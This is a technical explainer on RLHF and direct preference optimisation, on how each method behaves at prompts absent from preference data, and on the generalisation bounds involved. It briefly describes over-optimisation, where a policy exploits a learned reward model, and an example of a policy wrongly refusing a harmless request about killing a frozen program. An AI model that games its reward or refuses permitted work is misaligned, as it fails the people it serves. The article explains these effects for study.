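# Preference-based policy optimisation on states outside the preference data

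## States, comparisons and the two ways to train a policy

Preference-based policy optimisation trains a decision-making system on human judgements about which of two actions is better. Its main use is in language models. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training on many such judgements shifts the model towards the kind of answer that people mark. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators can judge answers to only a small share of the prompts that users will write, so much of a deployed model's use involves prompts that have no comparisons. The model's behaviour on those prompts depends on the training method as well as the data, and the common methods give different results.

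### The bandit setting

Theorists usually strip the problem down to a *contextual bandit*. A state $s$ arrives from a distribution $\rho$, the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, the pair earns a true reward $r(s,a)$, and the episode ends. For a language model the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, use this setting to study exactly the question of prompts outside the preference data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use it too, and argue that treating a response as one action loses little: once the model has chosen a token, the next state is simply the old text plus that token, with no further chance involved. The aim is a policy with a high value of

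$$r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\,[\,r(s,a)\,].$$

Nobody observes $r$, so the learner has only preference data, a list of $n$ triples $(s_i,a_i,a_i')$ where a person preferred $a_i$ to $a_i'$ in state $s_i$.

Getting from choices back to rewards takes a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

$$P(a\succ a'\mid s)=\frac{e^{r(s,a)}}{e^{r(s,a)}+e^{r(s,a')}}=\sigma\big(r(s,a)-r(s,a')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

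Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the Bradley–Terry model in their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. They assume that a person perceives each action's reward plus an independent random error from the Gumbel distribution, and chooses the action whose perceived reward is larger. Under this model, people choose the better action about 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and about 95% of the time when they differ by 3. The model rules out circular preferences. It also makes choices depend only on reward differences within a state, so adding any function of the state, $f(s)$, to the reward doesn't change any choice probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) depends on this property.

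### Fitting a reward model first

The older route has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood:

$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(s_i,a_i)-r(s_i,a_i')\big).$$

They then train the policy to score well under $\hat r$ while staying near a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations:

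$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}[\hat r(s,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big\}.$$

The penalty is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained policy's own actions. This is the *reverse* KL divergence, and measuring it requires samples from the policy in training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, that the penalty becomes infinite if the policy puts any probability on an action to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Developers want the penalty because $\hat r$ is only an estimate of the true reward. Optimising a policy hard enough against $\hat r$ will lead it to actions with a high learned reward and a poor true one, which is called over-optimisation.

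The expectation over $\rho$ can't be computed, so in practice we average over a finite list of states instead. Li and colleagues name two methods that use different lists. *Reward-model-based policy optimisation* (RMB-PO) uses $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the states in the preference data. The policy generates new actions in those states, and $\hat r$ scores them; the recorded actions are not used. RMB-PO+ follows the same procedure with a larger list that also includes unlabelled states, for which no one has compared actions.

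The names are recent, but the practice behind RMB-PO+ is older. Li and colleagues trace it to OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, among others, and Zeng and colleagues describe the standard RLHF protocol as taking two separate inputs, a preference dataset and a prompt dataset. So RMB-PO+ is arguably the ordinary case, and RMB-PO is a restricted version useful for isolating what the extra states contribute. Unlabelled prompts are easy to get, and one public collection, lmsys-chat-1m, has a million from real users.

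### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the two stages can collapse into one. Fix a state and a reward function $r$, and define

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{a}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

A little rearranging turns the penalised objective at $s$ into

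$$\beta\log Z(s)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The left-hand term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated reward. A smaller $\beta$ makes the optimal policy favour higher rewards more strongly. If the reference policy gives two actions equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the odds of the optimal policy choosing the higher-reward action over the other are about 73 to 27 at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.01$, the value in the bandit experiments of Li and colleagues, the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

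The formula is hard to use directly, since $Z(s)$ sums over every possible response. But it can be solved for the reward:

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s).$$

The awkward term depends on the state alone, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two actions in the same state. In that difference $\beta\log Z(s)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-fitting likelihood, with a trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

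$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_i'\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i'\mid s_i)}\right).$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ now serves as the reward and is called the policy's *implicit reward*. Training becomes a classification problem on pairs, with no sampling, and needs far fewer resources in practice. Wang and colleagues count four models that the usual RLHF pipeline holds in memory (policy, reference, reward and a value model that estimates future reward), and DPO drops the last two.

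The derivation depends on two conditions. Zeng and colleagues state that the closed form holds when one optimises over all possible policies, whereas a real network can represent only some of them. Li and colleagues point out that the derivation also requires reward learning and policy learning to share a training distribution. RMB-PO+ does not meet this second condition because its policy trains on states absent from the reward model's training data, so no single DPO-style loss reproduces it.

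| Method | Whose states | Whose actions | Whose scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | the preference data's | the two recorded in each comparison | no separate scorer: the human labels shape the policy's implicit reward directly |
| RMB-PO | the preference data's | the policy's own samples | an explicit reward model, fitted to the comparisons |
| RMB-PO+ | a larger set, including unlabelled states | the policy's own samples | the same explicit reward model |

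All three methods start from the same $n$ human comparisons. Each method further down the table uses more computation but no additional human judgements, so any gain from RMB-PO+ on an unlabelled state must come from the reward model's estimate for that state.

### Missing states and missing responses

Preference data can be incomplete in two ways. *State coverage* is how fully the data represent the states a policy meets in use. *Response coverage* is how fully they represent the possible responses to a given prompt. A dataset with two answers to each of a million varied prompts would fall short on response coverage, while one with a thousand answers to each of ten prompts would fall short on state coverage.

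*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) makes the same distinction for tests of reward models. Under prompt shift, the test prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts. Under response shift, the prompts come from the same distribution as in training, but a different source, such as another model, writes the responses.

In theoretical work, "coverage" often refers only to responses. Song and colleagues' main condition, for instance, bounds the ratio $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$ at every state that can occur. That ratio does not depend on whether a state is in the dataset, so a guarantee of this type should not be read as a guarantee about unlabelled prompts.

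The table shows why the distinction matters for choosing a method. Moving from DPO to RMB-PO changes the actions the policy trains on but not the states. The states change in the move from RMB-PO to RMB-PO+. In the token-by-token view of a language model, states and actions are harder to separate because the state includes the text so far, so an unfamiliar opening to a response puts the model in an unfamiliar state. The bandit view keeps the two separate but leaves out this effect.

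### Three ways for states to be missing

*Thin sampling* means that the preference data come from the right distribution but contain too few draws. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the state is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and there are 20 comparisons. On average, the widest gap left by 20 such draws covers about 17% of the interval. Any part of the interval can be drawn, so more comparisons from the same source would fill the gaps.

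An *omitted region* is a part of the state space that the preference data do not cover. Suppose annotators compare answers to English prompts only, and the model then serves people who write in English and in Portuguese. Collecting more English comparisons would still leave the Portuguese prompts without any. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that the labelling function defined by the training distribution is arbitrary where that distribution has no inputs. What a method does in an omitted region depends on something other than the preference data, such as pretraining or the way a network extends a pattern.

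A *change of domain* replaces the entire source of states. The standard example is a model trained on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and then used for the same task, summarisation, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

In the notation of *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts, the states are a mixture of domains, with one set of weights in training and another in use. Under thin sampling, the weights agree but the sample is small. With an omitted region, some domain has zero weight in training and positive weight in use, while the other domains appear in both. After a change of domain, training and use share no domain. Real datasets also contain intermediate cases, such as a language that makes up 0.1% of the comparisons, which is nominally present but in practice close to omitted.

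Experiments on a change of domain need care because they usually change more than the states. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which tests reward models across preference datasets, reports a mean prompt length of 162 tokens in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 565 in HelpSteer3. Preferred responses average 56 and 389 tokens. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 59% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 43% of its harmlessness pairs. Prompts, response styles and labelling standards all change together, so a drop in performance across datasets does not by itself show that unfamiliar prompts caused it. *TPO* (2026) accordingly models a shift in prompts separately from a shift in how people judge a given pair.

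### Optimality gap and accuracy

The *optimality gap*, $r(\pi^\star)-r(\hat\pi)$, is the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one, with the expectation over states met in use. Here $\pi^\star$ maximises true reward with no KL penalty, so it differs from the penalised optimum $\pi^*$ above, and a policy trained with $\beta>0$ would have a small gap even with a perfect reward model. Computing the gap requires the true reward, so this is possible only on synthetic problems; Li and colleagues estimate it on 5,000 sampled states. For language models, researchers instead use win rates judged by people or by another model.

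*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines *reward-model accuracy*, for a state and a distribution over pairs of actions, as the probability that $\hat r$ and $r$ put the pair in the same order. The paper then averages this probability over a set of states. Benchmarks use human labels in place of $r$, which lowers the maximum achievable accuracy. For example, if every pair had a reward difference of 1, the true reward would match only 73% of Bradley–Terry labels. The measure also applies to the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy.

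Even in a single state, two reward models with the same accuracy can lead to policies with different optimality gaps. If three actions have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, a reward model that swaps the bottom two ranks two of the three pairs correctly, and a policy that takes the model's top-scored action has no gap. A model that swaps the top two has the same accuracy, but the policy's gap is 0.5. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues more generally that ranking accuracy treats all mistakes as equally harmful, although some do no damage to training.

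Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Dividing a perfect reward model's scores by 100 leaves its accuracy at 100%, but by the closed form above it has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 100, which moves the optimal policy towards the reference. Developers commonly normalise reward scales, which corrects a uniform change of scale but doesn't help when a model separates some actions widely and gives nearly equal scores to the ones the policy produces. Razin and colleagues prove that such nearly equal scores slow training. However accurate the model is, the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of its scores under the starting policy.

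A reward model's accuracy also depends on where it is measured. The reward models in the 20-comparison experiment were 60% to 80% accurate on their own training pairs, which is little evidence of their accuracy between those pairs. Policy training makes this problem worse because it moves the policy towards new actions. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, identify that movement as the main reason why a reward model with low error on its data can still produce a policy far from the best.

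In language models, the two measures are only loosely related. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy was related to the quality of the resulting policy, but that policy quality varied considerably among reward models of similar accuracy. The relation was stronger for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the top-scored one, than for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict best-of-$n$ results, but that RLHF results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same base model. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy on HelpSteer3 and performance after RLHF, but the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation.

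## What direct preference optimisation does at states without comparisons

The DPO loss adds up one term per comparison, so its gradient does too. Write $m_i$ for the *margin* of the $i$th comparison, meaning the implicit reward of the preferred action minus that of the rejected one. Differentiating the loss with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(-m_i)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_i'\mid s_i)\big].$$

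A gradient step raises the preferred action's probability and lowers the rejected action's, with a weight $\sigma(-m_i)$ that shrinks as the margin $m_i$ grows. Each term of the loss depends on the policy only at $s_i$, so if a state $s$ appears in no comparison, the loss does not depend on $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$.

### Separate and shared parameters

Suppose the policy is a table with a separate row of parameters for each state. The row for an uncovered state gets a zero gradient at every step, so the policy there keeps its initial probabilities, which are those of the reference policy. If the row started with other values, it would keep those instead, because the loss has no term that pulls the policy towards the reference at that state. In DPO, $\beta$ acts directly only at the compared states, whereas the KL penalty in the two-stage objective applies at every state used for policy training.

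A language model, unlike a tabular policy, uses the same weights to compute its response to every prompt, so an update that lowers the loss at one prompt also changes the probabilities at others. Any change DPO makes at a prompt without comparisons is a side effect of updates on the prompts that have them.

### A worked example

In an example with two actions, A and B, the reference policy chooses each half the time. The trained policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its log-odds for A over B in state $s$ are $\theta\cdot d(s)$, where $d(s)$ is a fixed feature of the state. All the comparisons come from a state with $d=1$, where people prefer A. Training raises $\theta$ from 0 to 2.

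| State | $d(s)$ | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| compared | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| unseen | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| unseen | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| unseen | −1 | −2 | 0.12 |

Nobody has compared A and B in the last three states, so the trained policy's probabilities there don't depend on which action people would prefer in those states. Suppose that A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0 in every state. Training then lowers the expected reward at $d=-1$ from 0.5 under the reference policy to 0.12. Suppose instead that A's reward minus B's equals $d(s)$. Then B is the better action at $d=-1$, and the trained policy chooses it 88% of the time. Both suppositions fit every comparison in the dataset equally well, and more comparisons at $d=1$ would not show which is correct.

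The size of the side effect depends on $\beta$. If people at $d=1$ choose A in 88% of comparisons, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta\theta)=0.88$, so $\theta=2/\beta$. With $\beta=1$, $\theta=2$, as in the table. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting for language models, $\theta=20$, and the probability of A at $d=-1$ falls to about two in a billion. If people choose A every time, no finite $\theta$ minimises the loss, and the policy at the unseen states depends on when the developer stops training.

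### When the extrapolation is right

Im and Li (2025), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, study this side effect with many features instead of one. The paper first appeared as *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (2024), and the equations and the bound below come from that earlier version. They consider responses of one token and training of the last layer only. Let $g(s)$ be the network's final hidden vector for prompt $s$, and let $e_a$ be a vector with a 1 in the position of token $a$ and zeros elsewhere. For a new prompt $\tilde s$, with preferred response $\tilde a$ and rejected response $\tilde a'$, the margin $\tilde m$ changes during training at a rate proportional to

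$$\frac{\beta^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(-m_i)\;(e_{\tilde a}-e_{\tilde a'})^{\top}(e_{a_i}-e_{a_i'})\;g(\tilde s)^{\top}g(s_i).$$

The middle factor compares the responses. It is 2 if the new prompt calls for the same preference between the same two tokens as training prompt $i$, −2 if it calls for the opposite preference, and 0 if the pairs have no token in common. The last factor measures the overlap between the two prompts' hidden vectors and plays the role that $d(s)$ played in the example. A training prompt has no effect on the new prompt if their hidden vectors are orthogonal.

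So extrapolation helps when people want the same thing from prompts with similar hidden vectors. In the earlier example, the comparisons are in English and some users write in Portuguese. If pretraining has given a Portuguese question nearly the same vector as its English translation, the English comparisons move the policy in the same direction for both, which is an improvement if both groups of users want the same kind of answer. Extrapolation goes wrong when the vectors are similar but the preferences differ. Suppose annotators prefer responses that refuse requests about killing people, and a user asks how to kill a frozen program. If the network represents the user's question similarly to those requests, DPO makes the policy more likely to refuse it too.

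Im and Li's generalisation bound applies to a case where similarity and preference do go together. They assume $K$ concepts, such as personality traits, each with two clusters of prompts: one cluster that fits the concept and one that contradicts it. The hidden vectors in a cluster follow a Gaussian distribution, and the directions that separate the clusters are orthogonal from one concept to the next. All prompts in a cluster have the same preferred response and the same rejected response. Training uses $Q$ examples from every cluster, and new examples come from those same clusters. If $Q$ is at least 40, the clusters are tight enough (standard deviation at most $1/(4\sqrt{Q})$ in each direction), the hidden vector has at most $5Q$ dimensions, and different concepts share few response tokens, then after a short period of training, with a probability that approaches 1 as $Q$ grows,

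$$P(\tilde m\le 0)\;\le\;2KQ^{2}e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}.$$

The left-hand side is the chance that the implicit reward ranks a new pair wrongly. The bound worsens with more concepts and tends to zero as $Q$ grows without limit, but at realistic sizes it exceeds 1 and so places no limit on that chance. With one concept and 500 examples per cluster, the right-hand side is about 227,000. It keeps rising until about 5.3 million examples per cluster and falls below 1 only beyond roughly 5.6 billion. Im and Li present it as a simplified form of a tighter bound. The guarantee also covers only the sign of the margin. A positive margin means the policy has moved towards the preferred response relative to the reference, so a policy that initially favoured the rejected response strongly can have a positive margin and still choose that response most of the time.

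Im and Li's experiments use Anthropic's persona dataset, which has 500 statements that fit each persona and 500 that don't. The model must answer yes or no when asked whether it would say a statement. In Llama-2-7B, the hidden vectors of different personas have a large component in common, and the remaining parts are close to orthogonal, as the theory assumes. Im and Li then trained all of the model's weights with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas. The more personas they used, the more slowly the margins grew, on both the training statements and new ones.

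For an omitted region, the equation is more informative than the bound. If a persona is absent from training and orthogonal to all the others, its statements overlap with the training statements only through the common component. If the preferred answer is "yes" for half of the training statements and "no" for the other half, their effects roughly cancel, and the policy stays near the reference. Im and Li restrict the guarantee to the training distribution and warn that the overlaps may mean little for a prompt that the training set represents poorly.

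### Probing language models on unseen prompts

One can measure how far updates on one set of prompts carry over to another. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions with rated responses from several models. They then took prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which the DPO training had not used, and recorded the final model's response to each. At earlier checkpoints, they computed the gradient of the DPO loss on UltraFeedback pairs and the gradient of the negative log-probability of the recorded responses. If the inner product of the two gradients is positive, a small DPO step at that checkpoint would make the recorded responses more likely. The inner product agreed almost perfectly with the measured effect of single steps.

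The DPO gradient is the sum of a part that raises the probability of preferred responses and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones, so the two parts can also be scored separately. The score of the full gradient was positive across the checkpoints, including for the helpfulness prompts. Comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts therefore kept moving the model in a fairly steady direction on prompts that had no comparisons. By contrast, the corresponding score for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF pipelines, stayed close to zero and slightly negative on the same kind of prompts.

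One part of the DPO gradient raises the probability of preferred responses, and the other lowers the probability of rejected ones. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the first part accounted for most of the effect, and the second had no clear effect. On the helpfulness prompts, raising preferred responses moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while lowering rejected ones moved it away. Later these effects reversed. In Qwen3-1.7B the reversal happened between steps 120 and 150, and it also appeared when Wang and colleagues sampled the final responses at random instead of taking the most likely token each time.

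These scores measure movement towards the model's final answers, whether good or bad. To measure quality, Wang and colleagues used AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges whether a response to each of a set of instructions is better than the response from the model before DPO. Training only on preferred responses in the early phase lowered the win rate, and so did training only on rejected ones in the late phase. Each part therefore seems to help even while it moves the model away from its final answers.

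Gradually shifting weight from the first part to the second did better than standard DPO. Across several alternative schedules, the win rate rose from 72% to 84–88% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 67% to 70–78% for Llama3-8B. The comparisons were the same throughout, so the weighting of the two parts can matter a good deal for prompts outside the preference data. However, the win rates aren't corrected for response length, and longer answers may account for some of the gain. The helpfulness prompts are also a fairly mild test, since they involve much the same kind of help as the UltraFeedback prompts. The reversal suggests one way rejected responses could contribute to generalisation, but the experiments don't show that it would carry over to a very different domain.

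### Guarding against a shift in prompts

Standard DPO minimises its average loss over the comparisons that it has. *Distributionally robust* DPO minimises the highest average loss over a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions near the training distribution:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(s,a,a';\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss on a single comparison. It needs no reward model and no extra prompts. The choice of $\mathcal{U}$ determines which shifts it guards against.

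One choice, used by KLDPO, is the set of all distributions $Q$ within some KL divergence of the training distribution $P$. If the divergence is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, it is infinite whenever $Q$ gives weight to a state that $P$ lacks, so the distributions in the set can reweight the existing comparisons but cannot add a state. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Its set can include distributions that give weight to states missing from the data, if those states are close enough to states in the data.

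The method in *TPO* builds $\mathcal{U}$ in three parts. The first part lets the proportions of known groups of comparisons change. The second lets prompts change, and the third lets a small fraction of the preference labels flip. For the prompt part, take a comparison whose prompt has embedding $h_i$. The method replaces its loss by

$$\max_{\delta}\Big\{\ell(h_i+\delta,\,a_i,\,a_i';\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

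The method searches for the small change $\delta$ in the prompt's embedding that most increases the loss, then trains the policy to rank the pair correctly with that change as well. The two responses and the label stay the same. In practice, the method uses a single gradient step to find $\delta$ and caps its size.

The main test of *TPO* uses short social-media texts. The policy continues a text from its first four tokens, and a learned scorer of emotions decides which continuation wins. To create a shift in prompts, the experimenters replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym, from a list of six words such as "happy" and "afraid". The results for the full method are preference accuracies, in per cent:

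| Model | No shift: DPO → TPO | Prompt shift: DPO → TPO | Prompt shift, worst group: DPO → TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 86.9 → 87.0 | 83.2 → 85.5 | 77.0 → 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.6 → 79.7 | 77.4 → 80.3 | 76.9 → 77.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 88.8 → 90.6 | 87.8 → 89.1 | 85.4 → 86.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 85.2 → 90.6 | 86.2 → 91.1 | 84.7 → 89.1 |

The full method beats DPO in every cell, but the gains are hard to attribute to robustness against new prompts. On both LLaMA models the average gain is larger without a shift than with one, which looks more like a general improvement in training. The shift is also small. It never lowered DPO's score by as much as four points, and on LLaMA-3.2-3B the score rose slightly.

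The researchers also ran the prompt part alone on the two smaller models. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, it raised average accuracy under prompt shift from 83.2% to 84.7% and worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 81.1%. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, average accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.7%, about one standard deviation across three runs, and worst-group accuracy did not improve. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, the part that guards against flipped labels did better under prompt shift than the prompt part, which was designed for that shift.

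### Why a worst case cannot supply missing preferences

Synonyms are a favourable case because the right preference almost certainly stays the same when "happy" becomes "glad". The prompt part of *TPO* relies on this when it carries each label over unchanged to the altered prompt. The assumption is often sensible where sampling is thin, but it may be false in a region the data omit, and the training data cannot be used to check it there.

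In the worked example, suppose that robust training covers every state within a distance $r$ of $d=1$, with the label "A is better" at all of them, and leave out the penalty on $\delta$ for simplicity. If $r$ is below 1, the hardest state in the range has $d=1-r$, which is still positive, so a larger $\theta$ still lowers the loss. Training therefore raises $\theta$ and makes A less likely at $d=-1$, as ordinary DPO does. If $r$ is above 1, the range includes states with negative $d$. No nonzero $\theta$ can then favour A across the whole range, so the best choice is $\theta=0$. The policy returns to the reference everywhere, including at $d=1$, where people did state a preference. A more flexible policy could favour A at both ends, but training would still be copying the label from $d=1$ to $d=-1$, where nobody had checked it.

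The group part has a similar limit. It can give more weight to a group with few comparisons, but a group with none has no loss to weight. The method's convergence guarantee also assumes that the preferred and rejected responses in training differ along every feature the policy uses. If they never differ along some feature, the error bound becomes infinite.

One could avoid copying labels by allowing either label in the worst case at an uncovered state. *TPO* shows that when half or more of the labels may flip, the margin that minimises the worst-case loss is zero. The policy would then have the same odds between the two actions as the reference policy. This may be reasonable for a developer who trusts the reference policy in that region, and a table-based policy trained with ordinary DPO reaches the same outcome without robust training.

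## What a learned reward model adds, and where its errors enter

A reward model fitted to the same comparisons can score any action in any state, including states that the comparisons don't cover. The score may be wrong, but it gives the policy a direct training signal where the DPO loss has no term.

### The training loop

RMB-PO first fits $\hat r$ to the comparisons and freezes it. It then repeats four steps:

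1. Draw a state $s$ from the training list.
2. Sample one or more actions from the current policy at $s$.
3. Give each action a penalised score, $\hat r(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$.
4. Change the policy's parameters so that actions with above-average scores become more likely.

In its simplest form, the last step follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big(\hat r(s,a)-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}-b(s)\Big)\Big],$$

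where $b(s)$ is a baseline such as the average penalised score at $s$. The baseline reduces noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

In an example state with two actions, the reference policy picks each half the time, the learned rewards are 1.2 and 0.4, and $\beta=0.4$. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so the penalty is zero and the penalised scores equal the learned rewards. Training makes the first action more likely, which lowers its penalised score and raises the other's. When the probabilities reach 88% and 12%, both scores are about 0.97 and the policy stops changing.

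RMB-PO+ runs the same loop as RMB-PO on a longer list of states. If annotators compared only English answers, the reward model can still score Portuguese ones, but RMB-PO has no Portuguese prompts on its list, so it never computes those scores. Like DPO, it changes Portuguese answers only as a side effect of training on English ones. RMB-PO+ can add Portuguese prompts to the list and shift the policy towards whichever Portuguese answers the reward model scores highly.

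### A bound with three errors

Li and colleagues bound the optimality gap by separating three errors. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the training list has $m$ states. For any function $f(s,a)$, let $f(\pi)$ be its expected value over states in use and the policy's actions, and let $f_m(\pi)$ be the same expectation with the $m$ listed states in place of the states in use. The *reward error* and the *state-sampling error* are

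$$\varepsilon_r=\sup_{s,a}|\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)|,\qquad \varepsilon_s=\sup_\pi\ \sup_{f:\,\mathcal S\times\mathcal A\to[0,1]}\big[f(\pi)-f_m(\pi)\big].$$

Proposition 1 sets $\beta=0$, so the learned policy $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat r_m(\pi)$ with no penalty. Its gap then satisfies

$$r(\pi^\star)-r(\hat\pi)\le 2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_s.$$

To prove it, write the gap as a sum of five differences:

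$$\begin{aligned}r(\pi^\star)-r(\hat\pi)=\;&[r(\pi^\star)-r_m(\pi^\star)]+[r_m(\pi^\star)-\hat r_m(\pi^\star)]+[\hat r_m(\pi^\star)-\hat r_m(\hat\pi)]\\&+[\hat r_m(\hat\pi)-r_m(\hat\pi)]+[r_m(\hat\pi)-r(\hat\pi)].\end{aligned}$$

The first and last brackets replace one set of states with the other, so each is at most $\varepsilon_s$. The bound on the last bracket follows from applying the definition to $f=1-r$. The second and fourth brackets replace one reward with the other, so each is at most $\varepsilon_r$. The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat r_m$.

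This bound covers RMB-PO and RMB-PO+, which differ only in the list. It assumes that training computes the expectation over the policy's actions exactly. In practice, training samples actions, but Li and colleagues ignore the resulting error because more computation can reduce it. For a method that uses only the two recorded actions in each state, they add an *action-sampling error* $\varepsilon_a$, the largest error that can come from replacing the policy's action distribution with the recorded actions. The same argument then has two more brackets, and the bound becomes $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_s+2\varepsilon_a$.

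### How much the bound establishes

Li and colleagues say that the reward error vanishes as the preference data grow without limit. This requires the data to eventually cover every state and action, or the model class to tie uncovered states to covered ones, because $\varepsilon_r$ is a supremum over all states. If the reward model is within 0.01 of the truth on English prompts but off by as much as 0.8 on Portuguese ones, $\varepsilon_r$ is 0.8, and a million more English comparisons may not reduce it. The comparisons also determine $\hat r$ only up to an added function of the state, so the claim also requires choosing that function. The choice does not affect which policy is best under $\hat r$, so one can choose the function that makes $\varepsilon_r$ smallest.

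Extra unlabelled states can reduce only $\varepsilon_s$. They reduce it if they bring the training list closer to the states in use, but a million prompts of the wrong kind could increase it. The bound does not show that extra states can also increase the reward error. Both reward brackets in the proof above involve only states on the training list, so the largest reward error on that list could replace $\varepsilon_r$. For RMB-PO, the list contains only compared states. Adding Portuguese prompts brings in the reward model's errors on Portuguese, so the reward term can rise while the state-sampling term falls.

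The definition of $\varepsilon_s$ is too strict for most problems of interest. Let $f$ be 0 at every listed state and 1 everywhere else. If states come from a continuous distribution, as in Li and colleagues' 20-comparison experiment, the listed states have total probability zero. Then $f(\pi)=1$ and $f_m(\pi)=0$, so $\varepsilon_s=1$ however long the list is. The bound is at least 2, although the gap cannot exceed 1. Prompts are discrete, but so many are possible that much the same problem arises.

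The remedy is to consider fewer policies and reward functions. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the error for a single policy chosen before the prompts are drawn. With $\beta=0$, the average over $m$ independent prompts from $\rho$ differs from its expectation by at most $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2m)}$ with probability $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, that is 0.043 for 1,000 prompts and 0.0043 for 100,000. If a developer picks among $M$ fixed checkpoints after seeing the prompts, $\log M$ is added to the numerator inside the square root. This supports the intuition that more states help, but the result is narrower than Proposition 1.

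Even when the bounds are informative, a smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller gap. If the reward model scores the worse action higher throughout some region, adding states from that region can reduce $\varepsilon_s$ and still make the policy worse. RMB-PO+ does perform better in Li and colleagues' experiments on synthetic bandits, but those results are separate evidence from the bounds.

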